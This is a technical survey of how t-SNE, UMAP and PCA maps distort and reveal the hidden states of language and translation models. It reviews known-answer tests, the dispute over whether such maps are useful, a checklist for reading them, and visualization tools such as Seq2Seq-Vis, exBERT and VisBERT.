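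$$-\sum_{i<j}\Big[v_{ij}\log w_{ij}+(1-v_{ij})\log(1-w_{ij})\Big]$$

The term with $v_{ij}$ pulls neighbors together, and the term with $1-v_{ij}$ pushes other points apart. To save time, the software computes the push for only a random sample of pairs. The two main settings are the number of neighbors (15 by default) and the minimum distance (0.1 by default). The minimum distance determines $a$ and $b$, and so how tightly points can pack. Users can also replace ordinary distance with one based on cosine similarity.

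De Bodt and colleagues describe t-SNE and UMAP as members of one family that differ mainly in how strongly they pull points together. UMAP pulls harder, so its clusters are more compact. On the Wikipedia paragraphs, UMAP separated large topics more clearly, while t-SNE brought out small ones, such as individual countries. PCA did neither, but it better preserved the large-scale arrangement. Across four datasets, PCA and MDS best preserved the ranking of distances between all pairs of points, and t-SNE preserved the largest share of nearest neighbors. Ning and colleagues chose UMAP over t-SNE because they expected it to preserve more of the large-scale arrangement. This is a common reason, but the distances between UMAP clusters still cannot be treated as measurements.

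### Tests with known answers

In *How to Use t-SNE Effectively*, Wattenberg, Viégas and Johnson (2016) tested t-SNE on small artificial datasets whose structure was known. In one, a cluster was ten times as spread out as another, but t-SNE drew them at about the same size because its adjustable $\sigma_i$ expands dense regions and shrinks sparse ones.

The gaps between clusters were no more reliable. The next dataset had three clusters of 50 points each, with one pair five times as far apart as another. At low perplexity, t-SNE drew the three clusters at equal distances, but at a perplexity of 50 the gaps looked right. When the clusters had 200 points each, none of the tested perplexities gave a good result, so no single perplexity is safe for every dataset.

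Wattenberg and colleagues also sampled 500 random points in 100 dimensions, with no real clusters. At a perplexity of 2, the t-SNE map showed pronounced clumps. At 30, it spread the points evenly, which fairly represents points that are all about 14 apart. The random start affected the map for some datasets but not for others. For points along a knotted loop, they ran t-SNE five times at each perplexity. At a perplexity of 2, two runs produced an unbroken circle and the other three each broke the loop in a different way. At 50, all five maps were the same apart from rotation and reflection.

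The clumps and broken loops appeared at a perplexity of 2, which is below the recommended range, so they are weak evidence of what happens in ordinary use. The errors in cluster size and distance, however, occurred within that range.

Bergam and colleagues showed that part of the problem lies in the formula. Suppose the square of every distance grows by the same constant $C$. Then

$$\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2+C}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)=\exp\!\left(-\frac{C}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)\exp\!\left(-\frac{d_{ij}^2}{2\sigma_i^2}\right)$$

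The factor containing $C$ appears in the numerator of $P_{j|i}$ and in every term of its denominator, so it cancels. If two groups have distances of 1 within each group and 3 between them, adding 1,000 to the squared distances changes them from 1 and 9 to 1,001 and 1,009. The distances are now 31.64 and 31.76, which differ by only 0.4%, yet t-SNE can produce the same maps from the new data as from the old.

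The silhouette score puts a number on the change. It compares a point's average distance $a$ to its own group with its average distance $b$ to the nearest other group:

$$S=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)}$$

In the example, the score falls from 0.67 to 0.004. Bergam and colleagues made the same kind of change to real measurements of 2,638 cells and obtained t-SNE maps that are hard to tell apart. A well-separated map therefore doesn't show how strongly the original vectors were separated.

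The same property can be useful because independent noise in many dimensions adds roughly the same amount to every squared distance, so t-SNE can recover groups that the noise had hidden. Bergam and colleagues acknowledge this, and earlier proofs showed that t-SNE separates groups that are far enough apart. But while the map makes small, meaningful differences in distance visible, it also exaggerates accidental ones, and it looks the same in both cases.

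A second weakness is that a single added point can erase the clusters from a t-SNE map. Bergam and colleagues sampled 400 points that formed two clear clusters in 2,000 dimensions, then added one point at the overall mean. In so many dimensions, random points are about 1.4 times as far from one another as from their mean, so the added point became the nearest neighbor of most others, and the two clusters disappeared from the t-SNE map. The PCA map hardly changed. Sentence vectors could conceivably include such a point by accident, because the average vector of a long and varied text may lie close to the overall mean.

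They also tested this on text, using 2,225 BBC news articles on five topics. RoBERTa, an encoder-only model, supplied sentence vectors of 1,024 numbers, the same width as in NLLB-200. Adding 220 points designed to disrupt the map halved its silhouette score. Adding 1,100 outliers far from all the articles did not weaken the clusters, because t-SNE drew the outliers among them. In a sample of 5,050 financial records, 50 of them fraudulent, t-SNE likewise mixed the fraudulent records with the rest, while PCA kept most of them apart. t-SNE is therefore a poor tool for finding unusual hidden states.

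Many researchers apply PCA before t-SNE. With this step, strongly and weakly separated data no longer produced identical maps, but the maps still looked similar. Early experiments with UMAP gave comparable results, although adding a single point disrupted the maps less.

### Repeated runs

Chance affects UMAP's maps much more on some datasets than on others. In *Visualizing Uncertainty in Non-linear Projections with Ensembles*, Nylund, Correll and Padilla (2026) ran UMAP with default settings on 31 datasets, 1,000 times on each of the smaller ones. On a dataset of circles in three dimensions, different runs showed different numbers of clusters, so two analysts with the same data and settings could reach different conclusions about how many groups there are.

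UMAP's maps of a single cloud of random points in three dimensions were nearly identical from run to run, but all of them showed dense and empty regions that the random process did not contain. UMAP had fitted the same chance variation in the sample each time. Agreement between runs rules out an unlucky initialization as the cause of a pattern, but the pattern may still come from chance in the sampling.

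Nylund and colleagues suggest adding a little random noise to the data before each run and plotting each point's median position across runs. Noise of 1% or 5% reduced the false patterns with little effect on measures of map quality. Heavier noise improved some measures of large-scale structure but damaged local neighborhoods.

### The defense of neighborhood maps

The sharpest dispute over these maps began in biology, where Chari and Pachter argued in *The specious art of single-cell genomics* (2023) that t-SNE and UMAP distort data too arbitrarily to be of much use, even for exploration. To illustrate this, they built a method that forces any dataset into the outline of an elephant. Its maps scored as well as or better than t-SNE and UMAP on two measures of how well a map preserves the distances between cell types and the spread within them.

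Lause, Berens and Kobak (2024), in *The art of seeing the elephant in the room*, reproduced those results but rejected the conclusion. Both measures concern distances, which t-SNE and UMAP do not aim to preserve, so they measured neighborhoods as well. Neighbor recall is the share of each point's $k$ nearest neighbors that remain among its $k$ nearest neighbors on the map, averaged over all points:

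$$\text{recall}_k=\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac{|N_k(i)\cap M_k(i)|}{k}$$

Here $N_k(i)$ is the set of neighbors among the original vectors and $M_k(i)$ is the set on the map. With $k=10$, recall was above 15% for t-SNE and UMAP on all three datasets and below 5% for PCA and the elephant. A second measure, neighbor accuracy, is how often a point's neighbors on the map belong to the same class. It was above 90% for t-SNE and UMAP and below 62% for PCA and the elephant.

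These figures refute the claim that the maps are as arbitrary as an elephant-shaped one, but they also show that the maps are coarse. No method reached a recall of 40%, so on average more than six of a point's ten nearest neighbors on the map were not among its ten nearest in the original space. The new neighbors were mostly of the right type, but a reader can't conclude from a map that two particular sentences are each other's closest match.

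The class labels came from earlier clustering of the same cells, which could have favored methods that draw clusters, so Lause and colleagues repeated the test on simulated cells with known types. They reached the same conclusion. Silhouette scores were also much higher on the t-SNE and UMAP maps than among the original vectors. They take this as a sign that high-dimensional distances are a poor guide to cell types, but given the proof by Bergam and colleagues, the higher scores could also reflect exaggerated clusters. Only information from outside the map, such as the simulated types, can decide between these explanations.

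The two sides disagree less about practice than their titles suggest. Lause and colleagues accept that the maps distort distances, and that researchers should not use them for further calculation and should confirm any finding in the original data. De Bodt and colleagues, who include Kobak and one of UMAP's inventors, agree. Damrich and Hamprecht, in *On UMAP's true loss function* (2021), also warn that researchers should never take insights from UMAP at face value. The two sides still disagree about whether to use the maps for exploration. Chari and Pachter object that nobody knows in advance which properties a map will preserve. The defenders reply that the maps preserve neighborhoods well enough to suggest hypotheses. For hidden states, the defenders seem to have the better case, provided researchers then test the hypotheses on the full vectors, which are always available.

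### How people read the maps

In practice, many users skip that test. *A Critical Analysis of the Usage of Dimensionality Reduction in Four Domains* (2025) covers biology, chemistry, physics and business, where researchers used PCA much more often than t-SNE or UMAP and often used maps to confirm ideas as well as to find them. De Bodt and colleagues also cite a 2025 paper by Jeon and colleagues, *Stop misusing t-SNE and UMAP for visual analytics*.

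Few studies have examined how people read the maps. According to de Bodt and colleagues' summary, users tend to disregard what a method optimizes and prefer maps that catch the eye, partly because the classes separate clearly. This preference favors methods that exaggerate clusters. Experts adjusted their preference to the dataset, while novices preferred gradual structures. Even specialists can be unsure what a map means. In *A General Framework for Comparing Embedding Visualizations Across Class-Label Hierarchies*, researchers compared two maps using a new display, and one machine-learning participant said, "Groups do jump out; I'm just not sure how to interpret it."

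Misreadings can have consequences outside the laboratory. Nylund and colleagues describe a UMAP map from a project to sequence the genomes of a million volunteers in the United States. The map showed what looked like distinct clusters by self-reported race, and critics objected that it falsely implied a biological basis for racial categories. De Bodt and colleagues explain that such a map can give this impression by placing a person with ancestors from two continents inside one cluster rather than between the two.

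### Comparing maps of different layers

To see how a model processes a sentence, a researcher might draw one map per layer and compare them side by side. If the maps are fitted separately, much of the apparent movement can be meaningless. The French sentences may be on the left in one layer and on the right in the next even if the model has not moved them. In PCA, $u_1$ and $-u_1$ have the same variance, so the map of layer 6 may be a mirror image of the map of layer 5. In t-SNE and UMAP, the loss depends only on distances between points on the map, so any rotation or reflection is equally good. Plotting software also often chooses a new scale for each picture.

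One remedy is to combine the hidden states of all layers into one dataset and fit a single joint map, so that every point has the same axes and scale. But the hidden states may differ more between layers than between sentences, in which case the two axes mainly show layer depth. In a joint t-SNE or UMAP map, each layer may form its own cluster, and the distances between these clusters are no more reliable than other distances on the map.

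Another option is to fit the layers separately and align the results. Procrustes alignment finds the rotation or reflection $R$, scale $s$ and shift $t$ that bring the points $z_i$ of one map as close as possible to the matching points $y_i$ of another:

$$\min_{s,R,t}\ \sum_{i=1}^{n}\lVert y_i-(s\,Rz_i+t)\rVert^2$$

Nylund and colleagues used this method to compare repeated runs, and it also works for layers because the same sentences pass through all of them. It removes arbitrary flips and rotations but can't correct the arbitrary placement of a cluster within a map. If it also changes the scale, it removes any real growth or shrinkage of the whole cloud. *Emblaze* (2022), which presents an interactive tool for comparing sets of vectors, refers to a version of UMAP that aligns the maps during fitting. This version limits how far each point may move from one map to the next, so some of the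 smoothness in the series comes from that limit.

With a fixed PCA basis, the researcher chooses $u_1$ and $u_2$ once and uses them, with the same mean and axis limits, for every layer. Movement on the map then corresponds to movement in the residual stream along those two directions. However, if representational drift moves the difference between French and English away from $u_1$ and $u_2$ in a later layer, the two languages will seem to merge on the map. Fitting the basis to the last layer can also make structure appear to develop gradually toward the end, because the fitted directions show that layer's structure best. A simple test for this is to fit the basis to a different layer and redraw the maps.

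A fixed basis is reasonable only within one residual stream, so it can't cover both the encoder and the decoder. If an encoder map and a decoder map contain the same sentences, an analyst can align their shapes, but the axes will not be comparable.

### A demonstration on GPT-2 and LLaMA

Ning and colleagues applied several of these methods to two decoder-only models, LLaMA-7B and GPT-2. They call the GPT-2 model Large, but the 12 layers they describe match the smallest version. They used 128 passages of 1,024 tokens for GPT-2 and 64 passages of 2,048 tokens for LLaMA, all from books published before 1919.

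To follow the hidden states from layer to layer, they fitted one PCA to all layers together. They first scaled every hidden state to length 1, because the much longer vectors in later layers would otherwise have dominated the map. This keeps each vector's direction but loses any information in its length. They also averaged the states before drawing them, because the full set would have covered the page. Averaging over passages keeps the differences between token positions, and averaging over positions keeps the differences between passages. Both keep the differences between layers.

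Both models show an orderly progression from the first layer to the last. Some of this order is expected because neighboring layers in a residual stream share most of their content. In GPT-2, every layer also contains a wavy line that comes from the vectors marking each token's position. Plotting all 15 pairs of six principal components showed this pattern in every pair for GPT-2, but in LLaMA it faded after the first few components. A single pair of axes would have hidden this difference. UMAP was not used here because it does not preserve geometric shapes.

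Their main finding is that, in the middle layers of both models, the attention and feed-forward outputs added to the residual stream occupy separate regions of the map. The separation appears with PCA, whether or not the vectors are scaled to length 1, and in every UMAP run they report. They fitted the UMAP map to 100,000 randomly chosen vectors and plotted 500,000 others on it, so the pattern is less likely to be an accident of the sample. Because PCA and UMAP optimize different things, their agreement is good evidence that the separation exists, but the width of the gap on the UMAP map is not evidence of its size.

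The same experiment shows how overlapping points can mislead. Some UMAP maps of LLaMA contained a few distant points that squeezed all the others into a small area. Ning and colleagues traced the distant points in one map to two sources. One was the feed-forward output for a full stop in a recipe, at layer 20 in their numbering. The other was the attention output of layer 19 in a different passage, mostly at vertical bars. The full stop and the bars practically coincided on the map, but the cosine similarity between the full stop and one of the bars was only about 0.08, compared with about 0.9 among the bars. UMAP had placed almost perpendicular vectors together, perhaps only because both were unlike everything else. Ning and colleagues spent a day adjusting the settings but did not eliminate the outliers entirely.

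### Checks for any map

Most of these checks need only the caption and the original vectors.

1. For a PCA map, find the share of variance that the two axes cover, and look at the third and fourth components before concluding that two groups overlap. For t-SNE and UMAP, look for the neighbor recall and compare it with chance. With $k=10$ and 1,000 points, a random drawing would score about 1%.

2. Compare several random starts and several values of the perplexity or the number of neighbors. A caption should state the values and the software version. *Statistical method scDEED for detecting dubious 2D single-cell embeddings* offers an automatic procedure for choosing settings, developed for maps of cells.

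3. Run the same procedure on random vectors with the same number of points and dimensions. If these also form clusters, the clusters in the real map need other support. Adding 1% noise to the real vectors and drawing the map again is a useful second test.

4. Color the points by properties that should not matter. For hidden states, these include sentence length, token position and whether a token is punctuation. A cluster that looks like a topic may consist of short sentences.

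5. Look at the axes. One unit should have the same length in both directions. Tick marks on a t-SNE or UMAP map suggest that distances are measurable, which they are not, and de Bodt and colleagues advise leaving them out.

6. In a series of layers, find out whether the maps come from one fit, from aligned fits or from a fixed basis, and whether the axis limits stay the same. If the caption does not state this, disregard changes in position, rotation and size.

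7. Test the claim on the full vectors. If a map suggests that translations lie close together, count how often the nearest neighbor of an English sentence, in all 1,024 dimensions, is its French translation. If it suggests separate groups, compute the silhouette score from the original distances, because a score or a clustering based on the map inherits its distortions.

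## Maps of sentences and tokens in translation models

Researchers began mapping the hidden states of translation models before the Transformer existed. The first neural translators were recurrent networks, which update a hidden state after reading each word of a sentence. In *Learning Phrase Representations using RNN Encoder-Decoder for Statistical Machine Translation*, Cho, van Merriënboer and colleagues (2014) used a fast version of t-SNE to plot phrase vectors of 1,000 numbers each. They saw clusters of phrases about lengths of time, phrases about countries and regions, and phrases with similar grammar.

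*Sequence to Sequence Learning with Neural Networks* (Sutskever, Vinyals and Le, 2014) used PCA to map phrases from an English-French model that stored each sentence in 8,000 numbers. The map grouped phrases by meaning, which in these examples depended mainly on word order. Reordering the words moved a phrase on the map, but changing it from active to passive voice moved it little. PCA can hide differences between vectors but can't create them, so the map is better evidence that the vectors reflect word order than that they are unaffected by the passive. The phrases were chosen as examples, so neither result necessarily holds for ordinary text.

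### Google's translator and the interlingua

The best-known early map comes from Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*. They trained one recurrent model on several languages, with a token at the start of the input to select the output language. The model could translate between two languages that were never paired in training, which they call zero-shot translation. They wanted to know whether it had learned an interlingua, a representation of meaning that is the same for every language.

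Johnson and colleagues took 74 sentences that were available in English, Japanese and Korean. A model trained only on English-Japanese and English-Korean pairs translated each version into the other two languages, producing 444 translations over 9,978 decoding steps. At every step, the decoder receives a context vector, the attention-weighted sum of the encoder's hidden states, which corresponds roughly to the output of cross-attention in a Transformer. Johnson and colleagues used t-SNE to project all the context vectors into three dimensions and joined the steps of each translation with lines.

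The lines formed strands, and strands for the same sentence mostly lay together regardless of the languages. One cluster contained only translations of "The stratosphere extends from about 10km to about 50km in altitude", with all three source languages mixed. Johnson and colleagues concluded that such models learn "a form of interlingua".

Some of this grouping follows from the setup. The context vectors of one translation are all weighted sums of the same encoder states, so they would tend to lie together in any model. The Japanese and Korean translations of one English sentence also start from inputs that differ only in the language token. The six strands in a cluster therefore come from three source texts, and the informative result is that strands from different source texts lie together. t-SNE can exaggerate that closeness, and the paper gives no measured distances for this model.

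Johnson and colleagues got a less tidy map from a model trained on Portuguese to English and English to Spanish, but not on Portuguese to Spanish, which was therefore zero-shot. They mapped 459 translations of 153 sentences. One large region contained mainly zero-shot translations, while other zero-shot translations lay among those from the trained directions. The model's zero-shot translations scored 21.62 on BLEU, which measures how many word sequences a translation shares with a human one on a scale to 100. Translating through English with two separate models scored 30.91.

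To check whether the separated region mattered, they compared each zero-shot translation with the same sentence in a trained direction. Since translations differ in length, they treated the context vectors of each one as points on a curve whose positions run from 0 to 1, and filled the gaps by linear interpolation. If the longer translation has $m$ steps, the dissimilarity $D$ is the average of the distances $d_1,\dots,d_m$ between the two curves at $m$ evenly spaced positions:

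$$D=\frac{d_1+d_2+\dots+d_m}{m}$$

When one translation has three steps and the other has five, the formula compares their curves at 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1. The shorter curve has real vectors at 0, ½ and 1 and interpolated vectors at ¼ and ¾. The correlation between this dissimilarity and BLEU was −0.42, so translations that lay farther from their trained counterparts tended to be worse. Dissimilarity accounts for about 18% of the variation in BLEU.

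This is stronger evidence than the map because it uses the full vectors of 1,024 numbers. However, the measure pairs steps by their relative position, so a difference in word order increases the distance even if the content is the same. Results from the two models suggest that how much languages share a representation varies between models and even between sentences.

Johnson and colleagues also tried mixing two output languages. They replaced the embedding of the language token with a weighted average of the embeddings for both languages, and raised the second language's weight from 0 to 1. Most outputs switched from one language to the other at a weight of around 0.5. Between Russian and Belarusian, however, one sentence came out in Ukrainian at weights of 0.44 and 0.46, although neither token was for Ukrainian. This result, which could not have been predicted from any map, suggests that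 the tokens of related languages have related embeddings.

### From a point on the map to training examples

Someone still has to work out what the points in a cluster on a map have in common. *Seq2Seq-Vis* (Strobelt, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2018) helps with this by linking each hidden state to sentences from the training data. The tool accepts recurrent, convolutional and Transformer models and is designed to help developers find the cause of a bad translation.

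The tool stores the hidden states of 50,000 training sentences in advance. For each encoder or decoder state of a new sentence, it finds the closest stored states, twenty in the main example. It draws the new states and their neighbors on one map, using t-SNE or a form of multidimensional scaling, and joins successive states into a path. Clicking on a point shows the neighbors' sentences with the matching word highlighted. The search uses the full vectors, so the map's distortions do not affect the list of neighbors. However, it ranks neighbors by dot product, which favors long vectors as well as those that point in a similar direction.

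The main example is a German sentence that means "The longest journeys begin, when it gets dark in the streets." The model had left out "dark" and written that the journey begins "when it gets to the streets". Strobelt and colleagues checked each stage of the translation:

- In the encoder, most neighbors of the German word "dunkel" were other uses of that word, so the encoder seemed to have represented it correctly.
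- In the decoder, the states at "gets" and "streets" lay close together on the map. In the neighboring training sentences, the next word was often "dark", "darker" or "darkness".
- The attention weight from "gets" to "dunkel" was high.
- In the list of likely next words, "to" was only slightly ahead of "dark".
- Beam search, which keeps only the few best partial translations at each step, had not kept any with "dark".

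The user can then test a "what if" edit. Forcing the decoder to write "dark" at that point produced the correct translation. Strobelt and colleagues concluded that the beam search was the most likely cause of the error and that a wider beam would probably have found the right word. They report no run with a wider beam. The edit shows that the model could finish the sentence correctly, but it doesn't fully rule out a fault in the prediction stage, which had ranked the wrong word first. The map helped much less with the diagnosis than the neighbors and the edit did.

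Other edits replace a source word with one that has a similar embedding, change the source sentence, or redirect the attention weights for one output word. Redirecting the weights is an intervention, a change made inside the model during a run to see whether the output changes. Unlike a map, an intervention can show that a connection affects the output.

The paths were more useful in a small model that rewrites dates. Strobelt and colleagues compared "March 21, 2000" with "May 21, 2000", which the model read letter by letter. They replaced t-SNE with a simpler plot of position in the text against a single number for the hidden state. The two paths separated at the letters that distinguish the months and came together again afterwards. At the "a" of "May", the nearest training examples were split almost evenly between March and May. When a translation model produced "in Stuttgart in Stuttgart",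 the decoder's path returned to almost the same place for the repeated phrase. These patterns are easy to believe because the right answer is known in advance.

*exBERT* (Hoover, Strobelt and Gehrmann, 2019) finds similar tokens without drawing a map. It takes the hidden state of a token in BERT and finds the 50 most similar token states in a text whose words carry grammatical labels. In an example that searched *The Wizard of Oz*, Hoover et al. masked the word "escape" in "The girl ran to a local pub to escape the din of her city" and repeated the search in each layer. In the first layer, the neighbors were mostly punctuation marks and words like "the". Some verbs appeared at layer 5, and verbs clearly dominated at layer 6. At the last layer, the model predicted verbs such as "pass", "see" and "hear" for the masked word.

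Lists of neighbors are easier to compare across layers than maps, because each layer gives the same measure, the share of neighbors that are verbs. Lists also have no axes to align and no clusters for the drawing method to exaggerate. But the search still depends on cosine similarity, which a few large coordinates can dominate, and one sentence and one book aren't enough to show at which layer BERT usually identifies a verb.

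### Linked maps of sentences and tokens

*Multilingual, Multi-scale and Multi-layer Visualization of Intermediate Representations* (Escolano, Costa-jussà and colleagues, 2019) presents a web tool that plots a model's sentences and tokens side by side. The user supplies the text and its vectors, which UMAP reduces to two dimensions. In the left-hand plot, each point is a sentence. Pointing at one displays its text and draws arrows to its translations. The right-hand plot shows all the tokens until the user selects one or more sentences, then shows only the tokens of those sentences and their translations.

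This addresses a problem with averages. If two sentences lie far apart, the token plot can suggest which words are responsible. However, the link depends on the quality of both maps, and UMAP fits them separately, so distances on the left don't correspond to distances on the right. The input for each sentence is a matrix with one vector per token, but the paper does not explain how the tool turns this matrix into the single vector needed to plot the sentence as a point.

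Another page of the tool shows a small sentence plot for every layer of a model at once. Escolano and colleagues tried these displays on three problems.

#### Occupations and gender

The first example uses vectors from ELMo, the recurrent network that Ethayarajh compared with BERT and GPT-2, rather than from a translation model. Each of the 1,019 sentences consisted of "I've known him/her for a long time, my friend works as a" and an occupation, such as "accounting clerk" or "nurse midwife". Escolano and colleagues treated the male and female versions as two languages.

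Sentences about similar occupations, such as "financial manager" and "personal financial advisor", lay close together in both versions. In the token plot, the words from the male and female sentences lay far apart for "financial manager" but together for "personal financial advisor". Escolano and colleagues concluded that the word vectors encode gender bias, and they note that earlier studies of the same kind of vectors agree.

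Their conclusion may be right, but the map is weak evidence for it. ELMo computes each word's vector from the surrounding sentence, so replacing "him" with "her" must change the vectors somewhat. The size of the change matters, but a large gap on a UMAP map does not measure it. The paper discusses two occupations and does not report how many others show the same pattern. It is also not obvious why a stereotype would affect financial managers but not financial advisors.

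A better test would measure the distance between the male and female vectors for each occupation, using all their coordinates, and compare it with the effect of a neutral change, such as replacing "a long time" with "many years". If the vectors contain a stereotype, the difference should also have a consistent direction, with mostly female occupations on one side and mostly male ones on the other.

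#### Three languages at the encoder output

The other two examples use a Transformer with a separate encoder and decoder for each language and no shared parameters. Escolano, Costa-jussà and Fonollosa (2019), in *From Bilingual to Multilingual Neural Machine Translation by Incremental Training*, describe how they trained it. They began with English and Spanish. Each encoder had to work with both decoders, so the training minimized five terms together:

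$$L=L_{XX}+L_{YY}+L_{XY}+L_{YX}+d$$

$L_{XX}$ and $L_{YY}$ are the errors in reproducing a sentence in its own language, and $L_{XY}$ and $L_{YX}$ are the errors in translating it. The last term, $d$, measures how much the two encoders' outputs differ. Adding French or German meant training a new encoder to work with the existing English decoder, which stayed fixed.

Choosing $d$ turned out to be difficult. When they used ordinary distance, the encoders moved all sentences into the same small region. The vectors then no longer told the decoder which sentence to translate, and it wrote text based only on its own previous words. They replaced distance with correlation, $d=1-c$, where

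$$c=\frac{\sum_i (h(x_i)-\bar h_X)(h(y_i)-\bar h_Y)}{\sqrt{\sum_i (h(x_i)-\bar h_X)^2\,\sum_i (h(y_i)-\bar h_Y)^2}}$$

Here $h(x_i)$ and $h(y_i)$ are the encoder outputs for a sentence and its translation, and $\bar h_X$ and $\bar h_Y$ are the average outputs for each language. Suppose one coordinate is 1, 2 and 3 for three Spanish sentences and 11, 12 and 13 for their English translations. The correlation is 1, so $d$ is 0, even though each English value is 10 higher than the Spanish one. The training therefore encourages encoder outputs to vary in the same way across languages without requiring their values to be close.

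For the tool's second example, Escolano and colleagues plotted the encoder outputs for 130 test sentences in English, Spanish and French. They selected the sentence "people accept orders." and then its token "people" to show how the two plots work together, but drew no conclusion about the layout. Escolano, Costa-jussà and Fonollosa did draw a conclusion from the layout of a map that also included German and used a single UMAP fit for all the languages. They had hoped that the languages would overlap, but each mostly formed its own cluster.

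Yet the model could translate, scoring 30.93 BLEU from French to English, compared with 31.81 for an ordinary Transformer trained on that pair alone. It scored 19.10 from French to Spanish even without training examples for that pair, although translating through English scored 29.09. The training objective helps explain the language clusters. As in the example with 1, 2 and 3, a constant difference between English and Spanish does not increase $d$, but it separates the languages on a map based on distances. A decoder can learn to disregard such a difference.

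The decoder maps looked different from the earlier ones. At the last attention block of the English decoder, sentences from the English, French and German encoders lay much closer together, apart from a small German cluster, while the Spanish ones stayed separate. Escolano, Costa-jussà and Fonollosa suggest this is because they trained the French and German encoders to suit that decoder. In the Spanish decoder, the versions coincided for only some sentences.

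They then read the translations of sentences on the map and found that closeness was not associated with better translations or higher BLEU scores, whereas Johnson and colleagues had found a moderate correlation. The results do not necessarily conflict, because Johnson and colleagues computed distances between full vectors for 153 sentences, while this comparison relied on inspecting a UMAP map. The computed distances deserve more weight than the visual inspection.

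#### The same sentences in six decoder layers

The third example plots the same sentences at each of a decoder's six layers. Escolano and colleagues take a layer to have "higher semantic implications" if it groups parallel sentences better than the layers before and after it. The higher layers, especially 4 and 5, seemed to group the translations best. They present this as a hint about what the layers do rather than a measurement.

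As evidence, they cite the ranges of the plots' axes, which indicate how far apart the points are. The tool also draws lines between very dissimilar translations. Pointing at a line displays the cosine distance, which is 1 minus the cosine similarity.

### Does the best-grouped layer carry the most meaning?

The paper does not state whether the plots come from fitting UMAP to each layer separately or to all layers together. A joint fit would at least give the axes the same scale, but if the layers were fitted separately, their axis ranges are not comparable.

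The tool draws a line between two vectors only when their cosine distance, which runs from 0 to 2, is above 1, meaning that they are more than 90 degrees apart. Pairs at distances of 0.01 and 0.9 both get no line. A strongly anisotropic layer may therefore have no lines at all, however poorly it matches translations.

It is also unclear whether the distances come from the full vectors or from the points on the map. Distances between map points would mean very little, because cosine distance depends on where the map lies relative to the origin, and that position is arbitrary in UMAP. For example, the points (1, 1) and (−1, −1) have a cosine distance of 2, but moving the whole map by 5 units in both directions puts them at (6, 6) and (4, 4), where their distance is 0. The tool could therefore draw a line for one layout and none for another with the same shape.

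Suppose, though, that layers 4 and 5 really do bring translations closest together. The rule can still go wrong, because it looks only at the distance between translations and has no baseline from unrelated sentences. Consider two layers with these average cosine similarities:

| | Translations | Unrelated sentences | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Layer A | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Layer B | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.01 |

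The rule selects layer B because translations are closer together there, but layer A is better at distinguishing a translation from any other sentence. The same problem occurred in the failed training runs of Escolano, Costa-jussà and Fonollosa. With ordinary distance as the fifth term, all sentences lay very close together, whether or not they meant the same thing. By the rule, these encoders would have carried a great deal of meaning even though they had stopped passing any to the decoder.

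Conversely, a layer can contain much information about meaning without grouping translations together. In the successful version of the same model, the English and Spanish representations could differ by a constant and still contain the same information about each sentence. Subtracting each language's average before plotting would remove that difference and reveal the correspondence between translations.

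Decoders raise another problem. Suppose an English decoder receives a Spanish and a French version of one sentence and writes the same translation for both. At each step, the words written so far have identical embeddings, so every distance between the two runs is 0 before the first layer, and only cross-attention can introduce differences. The rule would then select the embeddings as the most meaningful part of the decoder, although nothing from the source sentence has reached them yet. Near the top, the states must be similar again because they have to produce the same words. Good translations share many words even when they don't match exactly, so close grouping in layers 4 and 5 could mean that these layers are preparing to output the same English words.

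A fairer test needs only the vectors that the tool already loads. For each English sentence, a researcher can find the nearest of the 130 Spanish sentences in a given layer and count how often it is the translation. Guessing would be right about 0.8% of the time (1 in 130). The score is comparable across layers, requires no map, and falls to chance when all the vectors collapse. To separate meaning from wording in the decoder, the test should also include pairs whose translations mean the same but share few words. Measurements on a multilingual encoder, covered in a later section, give more direct evidence about the rule than the plots do.

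### Tokens in a question-answering model

van Aken, Winter and colleagues (2020), in *VisBERT*, followed tokens instead of sentences from layer to layer. They studied BERT models that answer a question by marking a passage in a text. Their tool draws one point for each token of the question and the text, and a slider moves through the 12 or 24 layers. Colors mark the question, the predicted answer and the supporting facts, which are the sentences needed to find the answer.

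The tool uses PCA because, in a comparison with t-SNE and another method, the groups on the PCA maps matched those from k-means, which sorts vectors into clusters without drawing them. The tool fits PCA separately for each text and each layer, so it can handle new texts at once, but a token may move across the screen simply because the axes changed.

In three collections of questions, van Aken and colleagues saw the same four phases:

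1. In the early layers, tokens group by topic, much as fixed word vectors do.
2. In the middle layers, names group with the words that describe them in that particular text.
3. In the third quarter of the layers, the tokens of the question join those of the supporting facts.
4. In the last layers, the answer separates from everything else.

When the model gave a wrong answer of the right type, such as the wrong person, the question's tokens had often clustered with those of the wrong fact in the third phase. When the answer was completely wrong, the tokens often stayed unclustered or kept their early grouping by topic. Clusters were more distinct when the model was confident.

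The last phase is almost inevitable, because the model picks the first and last tokens of the answer from the top-layer states, so training must make those tokens easy to pick out. The third phase is more interesting, since the training target does not include supporting facts. However, van Aken and colleagues do not report how often any of these patterns occurs. The tool also displays which phase a layer should belong to, so users know what to look for before they examine it. Researchers could test the observations about errors by measuring the distance between the question and each fact in the full vectors and checking how well it predicts wrong answers.

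It is unclear whether the four phases would appear in the encoder of a translation model. Such an encoder does not have to single out an answer, and its decoder may need every word of the input.

### An interface for text generators

Most tools of this period covered only encoders. *Visual Analytics for Generative Transformer Models* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents one for encoder-decoder and decoder-only models. Its opening map shows each document as a point. For an encoder-decoder, the tool averages the document's encoder states and projects the result with UMAP or t-SNE. Clicking a point opens a second map, which shows the decoder's hidden state for each output token. Users can color the points by document length or a quality score and hide those outside a chosen range.

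Two further displays show how the model handles the selected document. One shades every attention head by its importance. To estimate this, the tool scales the attention weights $A$ up from zero to their actual values and adds up how strongly the loss $L$ responds to head $j$ along the way:

$$\text{Attr}(A_j)=A_j\odot\int_{0}^{1}\frac{\partial L(\alpha A)}{\partial A_j}\,d\alpha$$

The other display applies a similar calculation to the input tokens and colors each one by its contribution to a chosen output token.

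Li and colleagues tried the interface on three models. The summarizer PEGASUS often inserts names that the source document does not contain, such as a full name where the document has only a surname. The input tokens that strongly influenced these invented names tended to be common words like "the", and the influence was spread over more tokens than for correct names. In an English-Chinese translation model, only a few attention heads were important. Some of these attended to neighboring words, and some cross-attention heads linked a Chinese word to the English word with the same meaning. The third model, the decoder-only GPT-2 Large, answered multiple-choice questions incorrectly when the wrong option was related to a word in the question. For example, it preferred "antedate" to "hasten" when asked what people who postpone work must do to finish on time.

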